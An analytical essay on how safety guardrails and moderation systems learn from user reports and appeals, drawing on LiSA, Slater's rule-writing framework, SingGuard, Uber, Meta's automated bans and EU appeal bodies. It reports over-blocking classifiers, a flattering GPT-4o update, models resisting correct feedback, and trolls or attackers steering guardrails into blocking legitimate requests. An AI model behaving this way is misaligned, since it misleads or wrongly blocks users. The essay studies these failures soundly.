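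The confidence score accounts for most of LiSA's resistance to noise. With 20% of labels flipped, Kim and colleagues ran the same memory with three ways of choosing which broad rules to give the guardrail. F1 was 0.854 when the guardrail received all the retrieved rules, 0.883 when the system selected rules by their plain share of correct cases, and 0.917 when it selected them by the beta confidence score. With clean reports, removing the score lowered F1 by only 0.003 on average, though results varied more from run to run. Removing the local rules lowered F1 by 0.031.

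The quality of the written rules mattered about as much as the quality of the reports. When Flash-Lite wrote the rules instead of the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 with clean reports fell to 0.915, slightly below the score when a fifth of the labels were flipped.

The noise in this test was also unusually easy to spot. There are only two labels, and the simulated users report only real mistakes, so flipping a corrected label restores the guardrail's original answer. For example, if the guardrail wrongly chose "refuse", the flipped report lists "refuse" as the correct answer. The system could have removed all the noise by dropping every report that agreed with the guardrail, which is the opposite of what an agreement filter does.

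Trolls complain about correct decisions and ask for the opposite label, which no simulated user did. Each flip was also independent of the others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be late, correlated or systematically wrong. The test therefore has little bearing on how LiSA would handle ten pupils coordinating false complaints.

### Where lock-in can return

LiSA doesn't discard a report for contradicting the guardrail, which removes the most direct cause of lock-in, but its way of counting support can cause lock-in again.

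When LiSA writes a new broad rule, it counts all of that day's reports with the same label as support and all the others as contradictions, whatever they are about. Suppose the school used LiSA and received ten reports a day, two about blocked banter and eight about harmful messages that the filter had delivered. A new rule allowing banter would start with two supports and eight contradictions, although none of the eight involved games. A rule with eight contradictions needs 20 supports. After a second day with the same mixture, the merged rule would have four supports and 16 contradictions, and it would never get enough support if the mixture stayed the same.

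Local rules wouldn't stop the filter from blocking banter either, because LiSA writes them only for groups of cases that contain both labels, and every banter report here is labeled harmless. The stored reports reach the model only if the system also finds a usable rule. Unless some other rule applied, the filter could keep blocking banter even with forty truthful reports in memory.

The same counting can also put a rule into effect too early. If five pupils complain one evening about five unrelated blocked messages, a rule based on one of those complaints starts with five supports and takes effect the next morning. Kim and colleagues' averages suggest that such accidents were rare or harmless in their tests. Counting only the reports about a rule's own subject would fix both faults, and the threshold of five would then require five supporting reports on that subject.

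A broad rule gains evidence from live decisions only while the guardrail is using it, so a waiting rule gains none from them. Kim and colleagues note this, and say that rebuilding the memory from all the reports each day partly offsets it. A waiting rule can still gain support if new reports lead to a similar rule that merges with it. It keeps waiting if such reports are rare, or if the stronger model words each new version too differently for the system to match them.

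*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar trap among shoppers. In its model, customers choose between two products after seeing how both have turned out for everyone before them. Only the chosen product gets a new review, so a better product with unlucky early reviews may never get the chance to recover.

When these customers judge each product by a pessimistic estimate, near the bottom of the plausible range, they get stuck on the worse one about as often as when they go by the average. A small share of sufficiently optimistic customers largely prevents this, because they keep trying the product that others have given up on. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) studied customers who each make several choices in a row, which gives them a reason to experiment. They proved that the group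 can still settle on the worse product, and concluded that someone outside the group has to arrange more exploration.

LiSA's confidence score is a pessimistic estimate of this kind. A rule with one supporting report and no contradictions could plausibly be from 22% to 97% accurate, and LiSA uses the 22% figure. The comparison with shoppers is imperfect because unused rules can still gain support from new reports, and because an optimistic guardrail might let an agent leak someone's medical records while trying out a bad rule.

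A guardrail, however, can try a rule without acting on it, which a shopper can't do with a product. The school's system could record what each waiting rule would have decided, without changing the filter's decisions. A teacher could then judge a random sample of the messages on which the rule and the filter disagree. If most of them turned out to be banter, the rule would gain the support it needed before the system used it to deliver any messages.

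## Reports that fit none of the existing categories

Storing reports until others agree works for gaming banter because pupils who report it truthfully all propose the same label, "harmless", which is on the school's list, but pupils who report the room 12 joke have no correct label to propose.

### Forty correct rejections

Suppose the joke spreads until 40 pupils have reported it. No category on the menu fits, so 22 pick threat, 15 pick profanity and 3 pick self-harm. For each report, a member of staff checks whether the message belongs in the category the pupil chose. It never does, so staff reject all 40 reports. Every rejection is correct under the school's rules, but the filter keeps delivering the joke.

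Another forty reports would make no difference, because the school has no category to count them under. Under Bayes' rule, a category that isn't on the list starts with zero probability, which no evidence can raise. Retraining can't add the category either. Of the five labels, "harmless" may well be the closest fit for a sentence that contains no threat or swear word.

Staff could bend the rules and accept the joke as a threat. The filter would then learn to block it, but the threat category would include messages that threaten nobody. A reviewer who applied the category's definition strictly would remove them. If the school scores pupils on their reports, the rejected reports would also count against the pupils who understood the joke.

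### Errors inside an existing category

The joke is coded, but coded language alone doesn't cause this problem. CyberWell, a group that campaigns against antisemitism online, lists "juice" and "tiny hat" in its *Policy Recommendations Regarding Meta Oversight Board Cases Involving Coded Language* among the code words that people use to attack Jews on Facebook and Instagram. These words look as innocent as "room 12", but Meta already prohibits attacks on people for their ethnicity, so a report about them fits an existing category.

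The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) describes two errors of this kind. The board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. Twelve people had reported the first, a video in Brazil, and 62 had reported the second, a comment in Ireland. Meta's rules already explicitly prohibited comparing Black people to apes, but its classifier rated the video acceptable and took no action on the comment because it failed to identify the language as English. Human reviewers upheld both decisions on appeal. Meta had at first assigned the Brazilian video to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. It removed both posts in July 2025, after the board took up the cases.

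Meta could correct these errors without changing its list, so the board asked for better training data. Meta replied in *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026) that it generally updates the classifier's training data every day and includes content from user reports. It will also add content that its more advanced AI has acted on, which may help the classifier keep up with slang but could also pass on the AI's mistakes.

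Even when a list has the right categories, reports can be lost if people file them under different ones. In April 2023 a Polish Facebook user posted a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption alluding to suicide. According to the Oversight Board, 11 people reported it 12 times, and Meta's automated systems prioritized only two of those reports for human review. Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Post in Polish targeting trans people* (2024) describes the three appeals that followed. A moderator reviewed one and found no violation of the policy on suicide and self-injury. The other two cited the hate speech policy, but Meta didn't send them to a moderator because it merges repeated reports of the same post, which saves work when they all make the same complaint but here left a different complaint unreviewed. Meta later decided that the post violated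 both policies.

### Who can add a category

In Slater's framework, language models perform nearly every step. GPT-4o reads each prompt together with the chatbot's answer and judges whether the answer is harmful. If it is, GPT-4 Turbo writes a rule to catch similar prompts, using either a word pattern or a reference example with a similarity threshold. Starting with no rules, the system wrote about 240 while processing 520 harmful prompts. In another test, rules written for half of the prompts blocked 68.5% of the other half before they reached the chatbot.

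The system writes new rules for catching harms that the judge already recognizes. Slater writes that it doesn't learn "what constitutes harm", because GPT-4o can recognize harm from the start. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o identified all 200 harmful examples, but they were blatant requests of familiar kinds. If GPT-4o mistook "that's so room 12" for a remark about a classroom, the system would write no rule. Staff can switch rules off, but the system doesn't use user reports.

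*SingGuard* comes with more than 80 types of risk, and an operator can replace them or add to them at run time by writing new ones. Its developers trained it on the same content under different rules, changing the correct label when the rules required it. The school could add "mocking pupils who get extra help, including by naming the room they go to", but the rule might not work well. On a test with changing rules, *SingGuard*'s most deliberate mode was right 74.15% of the time, compared with 64.65% for a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Someone at the school would also have to know about the joke before writing the rule.

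Pal and colleagues tested Uber's guardrail with a list of forbidden requests and with a list of permitted ones, on four kinds of assistant, including ones for banking and travel. The list of forbidden requests caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of requests unrelated to the assistant's job. The list of permitted requests caught 83.3% of the unrelated ones, and 93.5% after the team studied its errors and reworded it. The 93.5% may be too high, because those errors came from the same benchmark. With a list of permitted requests, the guardrail blocks anything that fits no category. That suits an assistant that books flights, but nobody could list everything that pupils are allowed to talk about.

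People must approve every change to Uber's lists. A separate program groups errors and drafts a revision, but it can't change labels or approve its own draft. Before the draft replaces the current version, it must pass tests on cases that weren't used to write it and run alongside the current version without affecting users.

| System | Who can add a category | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Slater's framework | Nobody while it runs, although it adds rules by itself | For a new rule, one answer that the judge model finds harmful |
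| *SingGuard* | The operator | None |
| Uber's guardrail | Staff, who review a drafted change | Errors or new uses, then tests on separate cases |

None of these designs includes a step in which users can name a harm that the list lacks.

### Language models that resist correction

The school could have a language model read the forty reports along with the pupils' explanations. Research on other tasks suggests that the model might keep its first answer even when the explanations are good.

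Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how well models use nearly ideal feedback. A model tried to answer a question. If it was wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The first model then tried again, using all its earlier attempts and the feedback, for up to ten rounds. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, general knowledge, science and multiplication, and the models tested were three versions of Llama and two of Claude 3.7.

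Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off, usually below what the models would have reached if they had used all the feedback. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15% to 25% short. Detailed explanations helped. One Llama model reached 73.3% on AIME with them, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

Jiang and colleagues then looked at the questions from four of the tasks that the Claude models still got wrong after ten rounds. A third model sorted these errors by cause, and its labels matched those of human annotators 96% of the time. Depending on the task and the Claude model, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of the errors to resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the Claude model failed to use it. It attributed at most 30.8% to poor feedback. The highest figures are based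 on few errors, since AIME has only 30 problems.

A model that judges reports has an easier job in one respect, because it only has to accept a correction, not work out the answer. But on multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. A model that has called the joke harmless might likewise repeat that ruling after being corrected. The models' confidence didn't predict which errors would persist, so the school couldn't use high confidence to find the rulings that are hard to correct. Different models got stuck on different questions, though, which is a reason to consult a second model before rejecting a report.

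These were 2025 models answering questions with definite answers. Newer models may be more receptive, as Gemini 3 Flash was to comments on planted errors in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. A judge that accepts explanations too easily would also be a problem, because trolls can write them too. It seems safer to let a model sort the reports but not discard them.

### How OpenAI added emotional reliance

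Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot at the expense of one's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI mentioned over-reliance as a safety concern on 2 May 2025, in its account of the flattering GPT-4o update. The company was already researching the subject but had not yet made that work part of its pre-launch checks. In August it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said the new model was better at avoiding unhealthy reliance and acknowledged that its systems had sometimes gone wrong in sensitive situations.

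On 27 October, nearly six months after the May post, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). These tests check a chatbot's answers, whereas the school's categories belong to a filter, but both lists determine which errors are counted.

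OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the new tests' results for the August version, which OpenAI released before the tests existed, and for an update from 3 October. A score of 1 means that the language-model graders found no answer that broke OpenAI's policies.

| Category | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
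| Eleven older categories | 0.653 to 0.933 | 0.706 to 0.959 |

The August version did worst in the two categories that nobody had been testing. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models handled badly, so failures are much more common in them than in ordinary conversations. But OpenAI built the older tests the same way, and no score in an older category changed by more than 0.125 between the two versions.

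A random audit would have been slow to find this harm, because OpenAI estimates that only about 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and a single affectionate message would hardly look like a new kind of harm. Defining the category also took judgement. More than 170 clinicians helped with the project, and those who rated answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI says it looks for such risks using evaluations, real conversations and user research, but doesn't say whether users' reports played a part.

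### Grouping the rejected reports

The school could begin by splitting its check into two decisions, one on whether the message did harm and the other on which category it belongs in. *SingGuard* used a similar split to prepare its training data. It discarded examples that failed the check on whether they were safe, but kept those that failed only the category check as hard cases or starting points for new examples.

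The menu needs an "other" option for reports that fit none of the existing categories, with space for a sentence of explanation. The filter shouldn't predict "other" as a category, because the reported messages held there may have nothing in common.

Software can group the stored reports by similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the software groups reports whose lists are close enough. Grouping the reported messages would collect forty copies of "that's so room 12", but might miss a variant that named the teacher who works there. The pupils' explanations would have more in common, since most would mention classmates who get help with reading. So the school should group reports by their explanations too.

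People then need to decide which groups to read. A minimum size such as Sangfor's 30 would leave out a joke that draws four reports a year. A school that receives a few dozen "other" reports a term can read them all, but a large platform has to choose, and a sudden increase may be a better signal than size. If a group normally gets one report a month and reports arrive independently, the chance of four or more in a month is about 1.9%. A platform that watched 1,000 such groups would get about 19 false alerts a month, few enough for people to read. It would also have to read a random sample of the small, steady groups, or it would never look at a harm that affects few people and doesn't spread.

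A group may belong in an existing category that lacks good examples, as the monkey emojis did, or the reporters may be mistaken. If reviewers decide on a new category, they have to define it and give examples of what does and doesn't belong, such as "that's so room 12" said about a slow classmate and "maths is in room 12 today". They can then search the archive for similar messages and reopen the reports that pupils had filed under threat or profanity. Running the current filter on all these cases, as OpenAI did with its August model, would show how many it had missed.

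### Pressure campaigns and drift

An open list gives trolls another target. A reviewer can check a complaint about an existing category against its definition, but a proposed category doesn't have one yet. Thirty pupils could describe a classmate's criticism of the football team as a new form of bullying, and on a large platform an organized group could do the same with criticism of a government. Automatic rule-writing makes this easier. Slater warns that attackers could cause the framework to write broad rules that block legitimate requests. One rule it wrote blocks prompts in which a word such as "hack" or "bypass" comes shortly before "passwords" or "security". It would block a pupil's question about what to do if someone is trying to bypass security on her laptop.

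Uber's procedure offers a partial defence because it separates proposing a change from approving it. The team also keeps near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign together, either in the cases used to propose a change or in the cases used to test it, so a campaign can't supply both the proposal and the evidence for it. At the school, thirty matching complaints would lead staff to read a group sooner, but they would still have to find that the messages hurt someone.

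Lists can grow too long even without trolls. Suppose each category of harm wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages, independently of the others. Four categories would block about 2%, and twenty would block 9.5%. In Pal and colleagues' tests, adding a list of forbidden requests to the improved list of permitted ones raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. The school could set a date to review each new category and drop it if staff have confirmed hardly any cases by then, unless the harm is rare but severe.

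Definitions also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists emotional reliance as one of six areas in which the company tests answers to users under 18. OpenAI cautions there that its policies, graders and tests change over time, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. A rising score could mean that the model has improved or that the definition has become easier to meet. An operator can distinguish the two explanations by running old and new models on the same version of the test.

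Tests meant to catch bad changes can also block good ones. Every new version of Uber's lists has to pass a set of cases whose labels the team considers unambiguous. If the school had a similar set that labeled "that's so room 12" harmless, a filter that learned to block the joke would score worse than the old one and might never go live. Staff who add a category therefore have to relabel the tests too, and someone needs the authority to overrule the old labels.

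## Appeals and who decides them

Someone must also be able to overrule the classifier in individual cases. When the school's filter blocks the gamer's message, he can appeal for a fresh decision. An appeal is a report from someone with a stake in the outcome. That stake makes people persistent and willing to explain themselves, but a pupil who sent a real threat wants the block lifted just as much. The judge can't simply believe everyone, because threats would get through, or always side with the filter, because appealing would then be pointless.

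### Automated bans at Meta

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would hand more of its rule enforcement to advanced AI systems, once each had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. A companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks of Meta's human experts.

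*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that by June language models were handling about half of the review requests that had once gone to people. For some kinds of violation, Meta aimed to automate at least 90% by the end of the year.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells several cases from a 21 July New York Times report on people who had lost their accounts and couldn't get them back. Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta turned her down and told her she could not request another review. According to Notebookcheck, Meta never said which post was the problem,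 so she had nothing specific to dispute.

Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken over the accounts. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a human review appeals.

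Constantin describes Hanson's rejection as automated, which seems to conflict with Meta's statement that people make the final decision. The word "final" may allow a model to reject most appeals before a person sees them. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, asked Meta in October whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals and how an appeal can work if the system that imposed the ban also judges it, but Meta didn't answer.

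Ströbele Romero also reports two cases from Germany in which the appeal process seems to have failed. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, followed Meta's link to contest a ban and saw a notice that his documents were under review, although he hadn't submitted any. Ann Austin, who founded the Hamburg arts platform PRAZZLE Arts, paid for subscriptions that are supposed to include human support. She reached a person once, but that person couldn't help.

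Prominent users got human attention sooner, so Meta can evidently arrange fast human review for at least a few accounts. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, during a national day of action, and restored it after about 90 minutes. In Brazil, where President Lula's campaign had taken Meta to the electoral court, the company said its measures included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

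### Meta's reply

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the Times that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had issued all five bans the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases aren't evidence that language models moderate badly, but they are still evidence about appeals, which were a chance to catch the older tools' mistakes.

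The 13% is a relative reduction, so the new systems would make 87 mistakes where human reviewers would make 100. A fuller version of the statement, quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), attributes both figures to Meta's "latest tests" and calls them averages. It doesn't give the underlying error rates or break them down by language or type of violation. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and that some moderation teams have only half their former staff. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional.

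The figures also don't cover what happens on appeal. Suppose human reviewers wrongly ban 1,000 people, all of whom appeal, and a second human reviewer repeats 20% of the mistakes, leaving 200 people wrongly banned. The new systems would wrongly ban only 870 people, but if a similar model judged their appeals and repeated 60% of the mistakes, 522 would stay banned. The new systems would leave fewer people wrongly banned after appeal only if the second review repeated fewer than 23% of the mistakes.

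Human judges can make mistakes too. In the monkey emoji cases, Meta's reviewers upheld both wrong decisions, and Meta first gave the Brazilian video to someone who didn't know Portuguese. A model that reads Portuguese might have done better. Models can also answer within seconds and spare people from looking at graphic material all day.

### The Oversight Board's criticism

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, published in June 2026, was its first decision on a permanent account ban. The board agreed with Meta's decision to ban the Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But it criticized how Meta bans people in general.

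The board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they couldn't appeal, or that no human seemed to be involved when they did. Some had received a rejection within moments. The board calls these experiences anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment. But the board's main objection doesn't depend on how common these experiences are. It writes that an appeal is not effective if companies "run the same decision through the same automated process" with the same inputs and expect a different result.

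The board therefore wants users to be able to give written reasons, perhaps with tags for exceptions such as satire or news reporting. Appeals would then include new information, even if a model still decided them. The gamer could write that he was about to play a match, which his original message didn't mention. A pupil who had sent a real threat could write the same, but the school could check whether there was a match that evening.

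The board also asks companies to prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation is enough for a ban. If the school picked those cases by choosing the messages with the most uncertain scores, the filter's confident mistakes, such as the gamer's message, would be the last to reach a person.

In this case, Meta also initially missed threats against the journalist. It reviewed them only because she knew people who worked there. After her first complaint, it removed a post that insulted her but left the threats up, and it found them after her second complaint. The board notes that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

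Because the case was a pilot, the board set out principles for the industry instead of making formal recommendations to Meta. Its charter doesn't let banned users appeal to it. In October it began a study of moderation by language models. The study, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), draws on confidential access to Meta's new system and invites comments on appeals and audits. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes the latest ban the board has agreed to examine. That ban began with a human reviewer's decision, and the account's owner never appealed.

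### When a second model makes the same mistake

A company could meet the board's objection by giving appeals to a different model. How much this helps depends on whether the two models tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose each gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, where 0 means that the errors are independent and 1 means that they always coincide. If both see the same information, the chance that the second judge repeats a mistake by the first is

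*e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*).

| Correlation between errors | Each judge wrong in 10% of cases | Each judge wrong in 5% | Each judge wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 32.5% | 28.8% | 26.5% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 52.5% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A more accurate second judge greatly improves a wronged person's chance of winning an appeal if its errors are independent of the first judge's, but hardly changes that chance if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, better models would still wrong fewer people, but about half of those people would lose their appeals.

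*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Across pairs of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

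Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or used the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and architectures. An operator that replaces both its classifier and its appeal judge with the best models available may therefore end up with a judge that is less independent of the classifier.

These percentages can't be used directly as *ρ* in the formula, because two models can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, while two judges who are both wrong about a ban must agree. In an experiment closer to an appeal, from the same paper, Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model mark the others' work, using its own answers as the key. The judge passed wrong answers when it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company. It also marked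 correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. An appeal judge that makes the same error as the classifier would reject a truthful correction in the same way.

They found a similar pattern in a task that needs more judgement, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. When one model rated a résumé higher or lower than a human did, the other models tended to differ from the human in the same direction. The correlation between these differences was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd rating by a person makes every model look wrong in the same way.

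They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Many of the excluded applicants may have been poor candidates, so not all of this agreement is error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low gains much less from being ranked by 19 others than they would if the models were independent.

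Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but with that many models, some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

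An operator could send an appeal to a person whenever the models disagree, instead of letting the majority decide. With 15 models, this might include most appeals, but with two or three the number would be manageable. Staff would also have to read a random sample of the appeals that the models reject unanimously, since the models could all be making the same mistake. They should reach their own view before they see the models' verdicts.

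### Outside routes in the European Union

In the EU, Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, people can also complain when a platform rejects their notice of illegal content, so the right to complain covers both kinds of error. On this wording, Hanson, who works from Portugal, should have received more than an automated reply.

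But "supervision" may not mean that someone reads every appeal. A reviewer who approves several hundred of a model's verdicts an hour is arguably supervising it, but will correct few of its mistakes. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (European Parliament, January 2026), a parliamentary question, asks the Commission how it enforces the ban on purely automated decisions.

Platforms want to automate complaint review because they receive so many complaints. According to Commission figures from February, reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. At two minutes each, reading all 165 million complaints would take 5.5 million hours, or roughly 1,500 full-time reviewers working for two years. The industry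 could afford that, since Meta alone had revenue of $201 billion last year. But two minutes is too short for a difficult case, and these figures cover only European complaints.

Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body that regulators have certified. One of these, the Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, among others, and is free for users. Its reviewers judge whether a platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives results for April 2025 to March 2026.

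| What the user disputed | Cases where reviewers saw the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | under 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

The reviewers disagreed with platforms most often, in 70% of cases, when users had reported content as hate speech and the platform had left it up.

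But the 2,907 cases in the table make up only 28% of the centre's decisions. In the other 7,378, mostly account suspensions, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Counting these as reversals would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%. If platforms had been right in all of them, the true rate would be 17%. The 35% for suspensions is even less certain, because platforms may be more likely to hand over content when they expect to win.

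A win may not get the user's account back either. The centre's decisions don't bind platforms, which only have to engage in good faith, and it doesn't receive consistent data on whether they comply. A decision takes 65 days on average, which is a long time for a business that depends on its account. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, uses 2025 data from several such bodies and also finds that limited participation and information sharing by platforms hold them back.

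### Why reversal rates aren't error rates

People choose which decisions to dispute, and they rarely dispute ones they think were fair, so a 59% reversal rate does not show that platforms get most decisions wrong. The table compares two filters that each block 100,000 messages, assuming that the judge who hears the appeals makes no mistakes.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages wrongly blocked | 2,000 | 20,000 |
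| Senders of those messages who appeal | 200 (10%) | 2,000 (10%) |
| Senders of rightly blocked messages who appeal | 490 (0.5%) | 4,800 (6%) |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 29% | 29% |

Filter B makes ten times as many mistakes as filter A, yet both have a reversal rate close to the 30% the Commission reported. The only other difference is that filter B's users are more willing to appeal when a block was correct, perhaps because appealing takes one click. To tell the filters apart, someone would have to review a random sample of blocked messages, including those whose senders never appealed.

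The reversal rate also depends on who decides the appeals. If a platform let a copy of its classifier decide them using the same information, almost none would succeed. The platform could then publish the lower reversal rate as a sign of better moderation, even though it had corrected nothing. Outside bodies are a partial check because their judges don't work for the platform, but they see only the disputes that users choose to bring to them.

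### What a successful appeal changes

If a teacher upholds the gamer's appeal and the school only delivers his message, the filter will block the next message like it, and he will have to appeal again. To correct the error, the school has to add the ruling to the filter's training data or rules. It could also search for similar blocked messages and release those whose senders never complained.

Companies rarely disclose which of these they do. Meta uses reported content to update one of its hate speech classifiers. Its page on the new AI systems describes testing before launch, continuous monitoring and adjustments when problems arise, but doesn't mention whether a successful appeal leads to any of these. In a case from Romania, TikTok told Appeals Centre Europe that it had carried out a decision to restore a user's post and remove the strike against the account, but this doesn't show whether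 TikTok's classifier would treat the next such post differently. Eder and colleagues write that the dispute system needs improvements, including feedback loops.

Feeding every successful appeal into training would cause new errors, however, because people win for different reasons. If hackers posted abusive material from Rodney's accounts, the classifier may have been right about the material and wrong only about who was responsible. A platform that restored her accounts and recorded the posts as harmless would teach the classifier to allow child abuse material. The No Kings suspension did not concern the content of a post. According to Meta's second explanation, security software had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles in rapid bursts.

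Default decisions are even worse training data. In 7,378 cases the user won without anyone at the centre seeing the content, so those results contain no information about whether the classifier was right.

An appeal can therefore correct a classifier only if the judge records the message at issue, the rule the classifier misapplied, and why the decision was wrong. This is one more reason to tell users which post led to a ban, since Hanson couldn't have identified the error even if she had won.

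### Appeals and exemptions at AI companies

People whom a chatbot's classifier blocks usually lose an answer rather than their account, so fewer of them have reason to appeal. The ways to appeal are also less formal. A thumbs-down at OpenAI records only that the user disagreed, whereas users who message Anthropic's support team can explain what the request was for. Anthropic passes blocked biology questions to a less capable model, which makes a mistaken block less of a problem for the user but probably also reduces the number of complaints.

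In biology and cybersecurity, an explanation may not be enough to decide an appeal, because the same question can come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. The judge needs to know who is asking. A company could vet certain customers and exempt them from a classifier, so that a virology institute, for example, would no longer have to appeal each blocked question.

An exemption corrects the decision for one customer but doesn't change the classifier, and it could make the classifier's errors last longer. For example, virologists are the most likely to notice when the classifier blocks a harmless question about viruses, and the best able to explain why the question is harmless. Once they are exempt, they no longer encounter these errors and can't report them, while a student who asks the same question is still blocked and may not know enough to object. The company could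 still collect some of the virologists' feedback by running the classifier on exempt customers' requests without blocking anything, and asking those customers, with their consent, to judge a sample of the requests it would have blocked.
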